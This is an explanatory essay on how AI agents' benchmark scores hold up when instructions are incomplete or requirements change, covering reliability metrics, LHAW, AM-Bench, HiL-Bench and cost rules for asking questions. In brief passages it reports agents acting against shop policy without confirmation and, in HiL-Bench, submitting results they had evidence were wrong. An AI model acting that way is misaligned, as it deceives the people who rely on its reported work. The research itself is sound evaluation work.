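# Whether Capability Gains in AI Agents Survive Incomplete Instructions, Changing Requirements and Costly Mistakes

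## What it would mean for a capability gain to survive

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database or a web browser, and acting on their results. Companies give agents ordinary office work. For example, a manager might ask an agent to merge duplicate entries in the company's customer records and correct the addresses, then use the records later. This is delegated work, meaning that the person relies on the result without watching or redoing each step.

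The request doesn't say which phone number to keep when two entries for the same woman differ, or whether a father and son with the same name and address count as one customer. Halfway through the task, the sales department decides it needs a separate entry for every branch office, so some merges that were correct are now wrong. If the agent merges the entries of two different customers and deletes one along with its unpaid invoices, the company may be unable to recover the deleted records.

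Researchers mostly measure agents on tasks without these features. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a starting environment (such as a copy of a database or a folder of code) and a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Newer agents score higher on such benchmarks every few months. Those scores alone don't show whether the manager with the customer records sees the same improvement. That involves several questions, which have different answers.

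### Agents, harnesses and scores

Benchmark designers deliberately remove ambiguity from their tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and that ambiguity in the instructions becomes noise in the scores. For *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service work, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) ran an agent on each task, read what happened, and rewrote the instructions until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. If the instructions did not specify a payment method, for instance, the customer might choose a different one on each attempt, and there would be no single correct final database to score against.

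The customer in τ-bench is a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who gave the task and answers the agent's questions. The agent therefore has to ask for some details, whereas Yao and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks supplied everything at the start. But the details already exist, and only one outcome is right. Requirements usually stay fixed too. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that benchmarks built on real code repositories largely assume that nothing changes once the agent has begun. Failure also does no lasting harm, because the researchers can discard the damaged test environment and start the next attempt from a fresh copy.

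Evaluators generally score an agent on the result it leaves behind. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. In τ-bench, a program checks that the final database matches the one correct version and that the agent told the customer everything required. The attempt scores 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. A test of the customer-records job could work the same way, by comparing the agent's table with one that an expert had prepared. This method is quick and objective, but it can miss misconduct along the way. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still score 1.

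The score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, prompts and limits. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls this software the scaffold, keeps "harness" for the program that runs the evaluation, and reports that the scaffold strongly affects both accuracy and cost. If a newer model runs in a better harness, we cannot credit the model with all of the rise in its score.

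### One success, or success every time

Agents behave differently from run to run, so researchers repeat each task. They summarise the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed.

The same agent can look nearly perfect or poor on the same task, depending on the metric. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.8^5, or 32.8%.

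Pass@k suits someone who delegates a task once only if they can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to measure code-writing models in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and pointed out that it amounts to letting an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests choose the best of k attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests has something like that oracle, but the manager does not. To find out which of five versions of the customer records is correct, somebody would have to do much of the checking that delegation was supposed to save. The five attempts would also need five untouched copies of the database, because on the live one the second attempt would start with whatever the first one broke.

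When a user delegates a task once without those advantages, the relevant number is the 80% chance of success on one attempt. The two statistics are equal in this case because k is 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also treats single-attempt success as central, because a user wants the task done without asking repeatedly.

Someone who delegates the same job every day needs pass^k. If the agent tidies each day's new records in the evening, the 80% agent gets through a five-day week without a failure about one time in three. At 90% per evening, the chance of twenty working days without a failure is about 12%. How much this matters depends on whether anybody checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent which succeeds on 90%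 of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system.

The 80% in a published result is normally an average over many tasks, and very different agents can have the same average. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, while another always succeeds on 80 of them and always fails the other 20. The first has the pass@5 of 99.97% and pass^5 of 32.8% calculated above, but the second has exactly 80% on both. Milletarì and Kundu therefore warn against putting an overall average into the formulas. They recommend computing the statistic for each task and then averaging the results.

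The lopsided agent is arguably the better one to employ, since a manager could learn which 20 jobs not to give it. It also illustrates when retrying is useless. If the request omits the fact needed to decide which phone number to keep, the agent has no more information on its fifth attempt than on its first.

Estimating pass^k from a handful of runs brings a further difficulty. With c successes in n runs of a task, the unbiased estimates are

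$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Each formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from the n recorded, that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). For eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, so an agent with few recorded runs can look more dependable than it is.

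### Three ways for a gain to survive

Everything so far concerns the clean condition, meaning the task as a benchmark normally gives it, with complete instructions, fixed requirements and no disturbance. In a stressed condition the agent gets the same task with information removed, a requirement changed or a fault introduced. Researchers need both. If they test an agent only on the altered task and it fails, they cannot tell whether the alteration threw it off or whether it could never do the task in the first place, as Huang and colleagues point out. (Their own remedy is to use matched continuations, two runs resumed from the same saved state of an agent's work, one disturbed and one not.)

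Stressed success is the share of attempts that succeed in the stressed condition. The gap is clean success minus stressed success, in percentage points. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of coding agents that start from different states of a project, computes this gap on the same tasks in both conditions. Retention is stressed success divided by clean success. Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio as their measure of robustness and cap it at 1, so an agent that does better under stress gets no extra credit. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which pairs ordinary tasks with disturbed versions of them, reports the fraction of clean success lost, so a 60% loss is a retention of 40%.

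In a hypothetical comparison, an older agent succeeds on 40% of clean tasks and 16% of stressed ones, while a newer agent succeeds on 80% and 32%.

| Measure | Older agent | Newer agent | Does the gain survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 40% | 80% | (this is the gain) |
| Stressed success | 16% | 32% | Yes, it doubles |
| Retention | 40% | 40% | Neutral, no change |
| Gap | 24 points | 48 points | No, it doubles |

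All three verdicts are correct because they concern different questions: whether the newer agent succeeds more often when conditions are bad, whether it keeps a larger share of its success rate under clean conditions, and whether it loses fewer percentage points.

A manager choosing between the two agents should compare their stressed success and pick the newer one, which gets twice as many stressed tasks right despite its larger gap. Retention is more useful for predicting real work from benchmark scores. If it stays near 40%, a 10-point rise on the benchmark would mean a gain of about 4 points on stressed tasks. The gap matters most to someone who takes the benchmark score at face value, because that person's overestimate would have grown with the score, from 24 points for the older agent to 48 for the newer one.

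The three tests also differ in difficulty. If the newer agent's clean success stays at 80%, any stressed success above 16% is an improvement on the older agent. Stressed success must exceed 32% to improve retention and 56% to narrow the gap, which means retaining more than 70% of clean success. Whenever clean success rises, a narrower gap guarantees higher retention, and higher retention guarantees more stressed success. The reverse does not hold, so evidence that newer agents succeed more often under stress does not establish that retention has improved or that the gap has narrowed.

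Researchers studying image classifiers met this problem earlier. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on an unfamiliar set of pictures with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the unfamiliar pictures, but it drops 14 points while the first drops 5. They call the first model more robust because accuracy on the standard test confounds the comparison. Their solution is to plot many models, use the trend to predict a model's accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures from its standard accuracy, and credit the model only for beating that prediction. If earlier agents had all kept 40% of their clean success, the newer invented agent would fall exactly on the trend, which would make it a better agent but not one with any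 special resistance to stress.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, and accept it only at the limit of perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Even a perfect score on clean tasks would not show that an agent can handle omissions and changes, unless the tasks already included them. An agent could score 100% on complete instructions and still guess badly when something was missing.

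Each measure can mislead by itself. The gap can't be larger than the clean score, so an agent that succeeds on 5% of clean tasks can lose at most 5 points and will look steady. Retention is unstable at low scores. If an agent succeeds on five of 100 clean tasks, one more or one fewer success under stress changes its retention by 20 points.

A stricter measure of retention counts only the tasks that the agent completed in both conditions. Suppose the newer agent attempts 100 tasks once in each condition and completes 80 clean and 32 under stress, but 8 of those 32 are tasks that it failed in the clean condition. Plain retention is 32 out of 80, or 40%, while the stricter figure is 24 out of 80, or 30%. Huang and colleagues report the stricter figure for coding agents. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) uses it for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, and warns that it must be read alongside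 the success rate. Each agent's figure is based on its own set of clean successes. A stronger agent's set probably includes harder tasks, on which it may be closer to failing.

For daily work, the choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of measure. If every task is equally hard, the newer agent's pass^5 falls from 32.8% on clean tasks to 0.34% on stressed tasks, and the older agent's falls from 1% to 0.01%. Both agents retain 40% of their performance on single attempts but only about 1% on runs of five. The newer agent is about thirty times more likely than the older one to complete five stressed tasks without a failure, but it will still almost always fail at least one.

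All of these figures also leave out severity, which is how much harm a mistake does, as distinct from how often mistakes occur. An agent that overlooks three duplicate customers and one that deletes a customer's unpaid invoices both score zero for the evening.

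## Instructions with information missing

A request can omit a fact, be ambiguous or contradict itself. Suppose the manager asks the agent to email the cleaned customer list to the auditor but gives neither a name nor an address. The agent then lacks a fact it needs. If she asks it to delete inactive customers, "inactive" could mean customers who closed their accounts or customers who have bought nothing for a year. If she wants one entry per customer, with every existing customer number still in use, her requirements conflict when some customers have several numbers and an entry can hold only one.

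If an agent is missing a fact, such as an auditor's address, it might find it in old correspondence. If an instruction is ambiguous, the agent might not notice, and delete the wrong customers without any sign of trouble. If two instructions contradict each other, searching can't resolve the conflict, because no result satisfies both and somebody has to decide which one to follow. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* covers all three problems, but researchers have more often studied missing facts alone, as Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *LHAW*.

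### Benign, divergent and outcome-critical gaps

Some missing facts hardly matter. Pu and colleagues at Scale AI classify each gap by running an agent several times on the incomplete request and comparing which of the task's checkpoints (tests of intermediate and final results) the agent passed in each run.

- A gap is **benign** if the agent succeeds and every run ends the same way. The agent has inferred the missing fact.
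- It is **divergent** if at least one run succeeds but the runs end differently.
- It is **outcome-critical** if every run fails.

One benign variant omitted the detail that a job description was for a newly graduated software engineer. Removing a detail can also turn a task into a different one that is still clear. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes a request for all users if the age range is removed, and an agent that answers it correctly will always fail the original test. The researchers used a language model to find and discard such cases.

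These labels depend on the agent as well as the gap. Among code-repair tasks with gaps labelled outcome-critical, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 45%, while GPT-5.2 solved none. The labels are also noisy because they rest on only a few runs. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt will fail three in a row 34% of the time (0.7³), making the gap look outcome-critical when it isn't.

### How LHAW removes information

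LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) is a procedure for turning a complete task into incomplete variants. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first splits the instructions into segments, each holding one piece of information such as a file name or a spending limit. It then sorts the segments into four kinds.

| Kind | What it tells the agent | An instruction that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary" (for whom, and how long?) |
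| Constraint | Which rules or limits apply | "List top customers" (by revenue or by number of orders?) |
| Input | Where the data or tools are | "Use the latest dataset" (which one, stored where?) |
| Context | Background knowledge | "Send the report to the team" (which team?) |

The model then gives every segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates how badly the task would suffer if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability estimates how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is

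$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

A required name for the output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent can't find the right one in the environment. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Finally, the model rewrites the instructions without one or two of the segments. Pu and colleagues compared deleting a segment with replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". On office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the variants with deletions and 19.2% of those with vague phrases. They suggest that an agent may notice when information is missing, whereas a vague phrase encourages it to make a confident wrong guess. The published variants use only deletion, so they may understate the harm done by vague instructions.

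Of the 285 tasks, 100 come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark whose tasks need many different connected tools. Another 100 come from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real code, and the remaining 85 come from TheAgentCompany, a simulation of office work at a software company.

### What agents lose, and what they recover by asking

Each agent attempted every variant three times on its own, and three times with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was GPT-4.1. It had the complete instructions and was supposed to answer only from them. On MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues measured these pass@3 scores:

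| Model | Complete instructions | Information missing | Missing, but may ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

All five models lost about half of their success and recovered a good part of it by asking questions. (Counts elsewhere in the paper imply that they asked in somewhat fewer runs, 63% rather than 73% for Opus 4.5.) GPT-5.2 gained 32 points and Opus 4.5 gained 31, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. In runs where they asked questions, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.73 and Opus 1.10.

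The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro a gain of 26 points in its main results but 31 in a breakdown by kind of missing information. The lower figure has better support. Gemini's scores on outcome-critical, divergent and benign variants, weighted by the number of each, average 72% with questions, and so do its scores by number of segments removed. A separate table lists its score on outcome-critical variants with questions as 62% rather than 52%, which would account for the extra five points. This discrepancy moves Gemini from below GPT-5.2 to above it, so small differences between models in this experiment don't mean much.

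Both models did worse when more information was removed. Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of the variants with one segment missing and 38.7% of those with two. GPT-5.2 fell much less, from 44.7% to 40.3%. Asking questions raised Opus's score by 13.2 points when one segment was missing and by 41.9 points when two were, presumably because the user had more to tell it. But the two groups contain different tasks, 38 with one removal and 62 with two, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

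Opus's success rate also depended on which kind of information was missing. It was around 40% for missing goals, for missing constraints and for missing inputs, but 92% for missing context. Only about a dozen variants lacked context, so this doesn't show that background knowledge is generally unnecessary.

Asking helped less on the other two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, average pass@3 across the models fell from 91% to 73% when information was missing, and recovered to 79% when the models could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs there and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. On TheAgentCompany, the average fell from 66% to 30% and recovered only to 37%. GPT-5.2 gained just 6.5 points on that benchmark despite asking in 87% of its runs, so asking often does not guarantee recovery.

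Pu and colleagues also varied what they told the agent about the user's availability, using Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. The agent asked 186 questions in 300 runs when told nothing, 266 when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It passed an average of 62.6% of checkpoints when told nothing, 64.9% with the waiting user and 56.0% with the busy one, compared with 39.3% when it couldn't ask questions. Telling an agent to limit interruptions may therefore lead to fewer questions and noticeably worse work.

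These results probably overstate how much agents ask in ordinary use. The instructions that introduced the question tool warned the agent that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would check for exact answers. Few managers add a warning like that, since they usually don't know they have left something out.

### How much of the fall is built in

The drop from 100% to 47% overstates the effect of an ordinary incomplete request. Pu and colleagues kept only those MCP-Atlas tasks that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts, which guaranteed all three models a score of 100% with the full instructions. Some of those successes must have been lucky, so part of the drop would have appeared even with unchanged instructions.

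This part is probably small. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were not used to choose the MCP-Atlas tasks, and their success rates still fell by 48 and 49 points. They retained 45% and 47% of their clean success, almost the same share as Opus 4.5.

The choice of variants affects the score more. The researchers generated 666 variants from MCP-Atlas and drew 100, aiming for 50 outcome-critical gaps, 30 divergent ones and 20 benign ones. Opus solved 14%, 73% and 90% of these groups respectively, or 47% overall. If they had instead drawn 20 outcome-critical and 50 benign gaps, the same agent would have scored about 70%.

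The problem is even clearer in SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the other 69, for a score of 69%. The definitions would produce exactly these results if the labels came from GPT-5.2's own runs. In that case, the researchers determined how far its score would fall with information missing when they chose how many variants of each kind to include.

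The results with questions are more reliable, because the agents faced the same variants with and without a user. Opus went from 14% to 70% on MCP-Atlas's outcome-critical gaps, a change far too large to be due to chance. LHAW is therefore good evidence that an agent stuck because it lacks a fact can often finish once it gets that fact. Measuring how often real requests leave agents stuck would require a sample of requests as people actually write them.

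Pass@3 also overstates how well an agent would do with only one attempt. If Opus typically solved its 47 variants in only one of three attempts, its success rate per attempt could be as low as 16%. This overstatement matters most for divergent gaps.

### Newer models and ambiguous requests

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success per attempt and tests more recent models. (It is a different benchmark from SWE-Shift, despite the matching surnames.) Each of its 48 practical tasks has six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Its "context" includes most of what LHAW calls input. Five models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. An attempt succeeded only if the agent completed the task and broke none of its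 rules.

With complete instructions, 76.5% of attempts succeeded. Success in the incomplete versions was much lower:

| What was unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

One task was to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the instruction was to provide "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with the goal missing included the file's location and some restrictions but did not state a task.

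In AM-Bench, missing information did more harm than ambiguity, whereas in LHAW, vague wording did more harm than deleting the information. These findings are compatible because AM-Bench's ambiguous requests still contain some of the information, while a vague phrase like "the file" contains almost none and makes it harder to notice that something is missing.

The zero for missing constraints is largely an artefact of the scoring. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete instructions forbade the agent to open certain protected material. The incomplete version dropped the ban and told the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appeared useful, but the evaluator still enforced the ban. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly more than with complete instructions, but all of these were scored as failures because the agents broke rules they had not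 been given. A conscientious human assistant might well have done the same. Average success across the other five conditions is still only 24%, less than a third of the clean rate.

In AM-Bench, agents that asked a question got no reply, and those that stopped to wait for one usually failed. Counting this as failure seems harsh when the request doesn't state a task. Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by replacing the score of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete task. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with missing constraints it reached only 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about rules they had no reason to suspect. Even these estimates assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start.

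The order of the models changed too. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led on complete instructions but came fourth and fifth on the average of the incomplete versions, with 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 24.8%, and the estimated replies did not alter this order. DeepSeek V4 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol by 16 points on pass@3 (39.9% against 23.9%) but by less than one point on pass^3 (11.0% against 10.3%), so most of its advantage came from tasks that it solved on some attempts but not all.

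### Guessing what the user did not say

People leave things out of instructions partly because they expect a sensible reader to fill them in. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models do this. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's requirements and left out the other 10. Programs and language-model judges then checked whether the output met each requirement, stated or not.

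Leaving a requirement out lowered the chance that the model would meet it by 22.6 points on average, but the effect varied widely. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so the omission was harmless. They were best at guessing format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a short summary, and much worse at guessing requirements that apply only in some circumstances (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about bad weather. The manager's rule for a father and son with the same name and address is of this second kind. It matters only when such a pair turns up, so she may not think to mention it, and the model is less likely to guess it.

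Models also met unstated requirements less consistently, with performance varying more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as it did for stated ones. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim, a requirement its users might never have written down because the old version met it anyway. An omission from the instructions that is harmless today may cause problems when the provider changes the model, even if the benchmark score goes up.

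Stating every requirement avoids omissions, but models follow each one less reliably when the prompt contains many. Given one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When Yang and colleagues put 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, and the models missed others because there were so many. For the average requirement, being in a crowded prompt reduces compliance less than being left out does, but crowding affects every requirement in the prompt, including those the model would have met without being told.

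These findings all concern models that write a single reply, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 are much less capable than the models in AM-Bench. Newer models may handle 19 requirements better, but it is less clear that they would guess at missing information more consistently, since a provider can change a model's default behavior in any update.

### Guidelines for what to include

If stating everything is counterproductive, people need to know which facts are worth stating. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) presents AGOPS, a method meant to identify these facts automatically by producing a checklist for a particular kind of task. The checklist for short programs includes, for example, whether a function should alter its input and what it should return in special cases.

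AGOPS needs a set of incomplete requests with known correct answers. One language model plays the user and writes a fuller request based on the incomplete one, the correct answer and a draft checklist. A second model tries to solve the task from that fuller request alone. Over many rounds, the procedure keeps and modifies the checklists that lead to correct solutions. The first model could write the answer into the request, so a filter rejects requests that copy too much of the answer.

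The incomplete requests lowered accuracy by between 10.9 and 95.3 points, depending on the model and the task. The largest drop was on school mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed, where GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 96% to 1%. This was mostly because it declined to answer 94.6% of the problems, which counted as failure even though declining was the right response to a problem that could not be solved. The drop on programming tasks, from 77% to 34%, is more worrying because the model never declined and wrote the wrong program instead.

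Richter and colleagues then tried two existing methods for improving prompts automatically, neither of which could consult the user. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed below 5%, because better wording cannot supply a number that the user left out. When a simulated user wrote requests with an AGOPS checklist, accuracy reached 90.6% in mathematics and 87.6% in programming, compared with 8.9% and 49.7% without the checklist.

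Real people might not gain as much, because the simulated user was given the correct answer and the researchers did not test the checklists on human users. Their filter can also miss an answer that the model has rephrased. On the programming tasks, the checklist requests scored 10.6 points higher than the supposedly complete ones. Richter and colleagues attribute this to omissions in the original specifications, which is plausible, but some leaked answers would have the same effect.

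They also gave the checklist to the model solving the task so it could ask the user about anything missing. After ten turns of conversation, this raised success by about 33 points in programming and 14 in mathematics. The user then doesn't have to know in advance what to mention, but the model has to recognise which items are missing and worth asking about.

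## When an agent should ask, and whether agents do

Questions take up the user's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything that a request leaves out. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance *p* that the agent's best guess is wrong, the loss *L* if it is wrong, and the cost *c* of the question. Guessing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Asking costs *c* and, if the answer settles the matter, nothing more. The agent should therefore ask when

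$$p \times L > c.$$

Suppose the agent tidying the customer records finds two entries with the same name and address, and there is an 80% chance that they belong to one customer. If they belong to a father and son and the agent merges them, the manager will need 120 minutes to separate their orders again. Merging without asking would therefore take 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes of her time on average, so a question that takes her five minutes saves 19 minutes on average. Asking and merging take her the same time on average when the chance of error is 5/120, or about 4%. An agent that is right about such pairs 97% of the time should merge them without asking.

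The same doubt can justify a question in one case and not in another. If a wrong guess would take only ten minutes to fix, a 20% chance of error costs two minutes on average and the agent should guess. If the merge would destroy invoices that somebody would need 100 hours to reconstruct, even a 1% chance of error costs an hour. (Some actions are harmful enough that an agent should decline to take them at all.)

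### When the answer may not help

This rule assumes that the manager knows the answer and that her answer settles the matter. Suppose instead that she can settle it only with probability *a*, and that otherwise the agent falls back on its guess. Asking then removes only a share *a* of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile when *a* × *p* × *L* > *c*. If she can settle half of such questions, asking saves 12 minutes and takes five. If she can settle only one in five, it saves 4.8 minutes, which is less than the five it takes.

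A wrong answer from a helper does more damage than "I don't know", because the agent gives up its own guess, which may have been right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the threshold for a small language model that can hand a problem to a larger one. The same arithmetic applies when the helper is a person. If the helper is right with probability *q*, asking leaves an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, where *c* is the loss from asking and *L* is the loss from a mistake. The agent should ask when its own chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*. With a manager who is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.9 − 5/120, or about 86%, so the agent with an 80% chance of being right should still ask. If she is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to about 76% and the agent should keep its own guess.

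The agent also has to know how likely it is to be wrong. If it puts the chance at 2% when the true figure is 20%, it will decide not to ask because it expects to lose 2.4 minutes, when the average loss is actually 24. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra loss that depends on how inaccurate these estimates are, and concludes that better estimates matter more than a better rule for using them. Current models may estimate this poorly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time.

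### Searching first, and sharing one person's attention

Guessing and asking aren't the only options, because the answer may be somewhere in the company's files. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search for a missing fact, ask about it, or get on with parts of the task that don't depend on it. (They trace the general approach back to Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh costs and benefits before engaging its user.)

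Let *r* be the chance that the fact is in the records and *s* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$\frac{r\,s\,(1-s)^k}{1-r+r\,(1-s)^k}.$$

With *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. Each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't recorded anywhere, so at some point the agent should stop looking and ask.

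Wang and colleagues count the interruption to the person, the time she takes to answer, and the delay to the task separately. Doing so shows that having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner, which the simple rule doesn't account for. An agent that still has hundreds of addresses to correct can send its question about the father and son immediately and correct addresses while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, in which case the manager has been interrupted but doesn't have to reply.

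If several agents share one manager, a question from one agent also delays the others. Wang and colleagues show that no ranking that scores each task separately always puts the questions in the best order, because the best order depends on what else is waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. These results assume that every answer is correct and that the agents know the chances of finding each fact, which real agents would have to estimate.

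### HiL-Bench

Testing whether agents ask when they should requires tasks with missing information and a helper who can supply it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) presents such a test. Half of its 300 tasks involve changing real software, and half involve answering a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

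Human experts put three to five "blockers" in every task. A blocker is a gap that prevents a correct result and that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. In one database task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in motor races without a definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California, but the schools named in it are in the south. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions.

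Most blockers become apparent only once the agent has started work. For instance, an agent that looks for the "overall" rating in a school database finds seven columns of ratings, any of which might be meant. To test this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the blockers by asking questions, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most blockers.

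Agents ask through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) to compare the question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer that the experts wrote. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question can resolve only one blocker, and a very general question resolves none.

Pass rates alone would reward an agent for asking about everything, so the benchmark also scores the questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

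$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. In the paper's example, an agent resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

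Ask-F1 doesn't measure how much time a question or a mistake takes, so it can conflict with the rule for asking. Suppose each unresolved blocker causes 120 minutes of rework and each question takes five minutes. The 50 questions take 250 minutes and prevent 480 minutes of rework, a net saving of 230 minutes. An agent that asks only one question, and a good one, saves 115 minutes, but its Ask-F1 is 33%, more than twice that of the agent that asks 50. Ask-F1 would be a better guide if each question took much longer, or if the manager stopped answering after the tenth.

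Trinh and colleagues gave each agent three attempts per task and measured pass@3:

| Model | SQL, complete information | SQL, must ask | Software, complete information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

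(The paper's prose gives the best scores with questions as 38% and 12%. The table is more likely to be right, since 39.3% and 9.4% average out to the 24.3% that Scale Labs lists for Opus 4.6 on its leaderboard.)

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, while Opus asked between four and five. When GPT-5.4 had to find "mentorship badges" in a database, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Opus sometimes failed even though it had noticed the problem. A language model that classified the failures found 20 database runs in which Opus had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, despite having the question tool available. In eight of them, Opus had clear evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents don't always ask when they notice a gap.

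All four models did worse on software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fall back on a common solution instead of detecting that something is missing. They can more easily detect that a company's private definition of an "overcrowded" school is missing.

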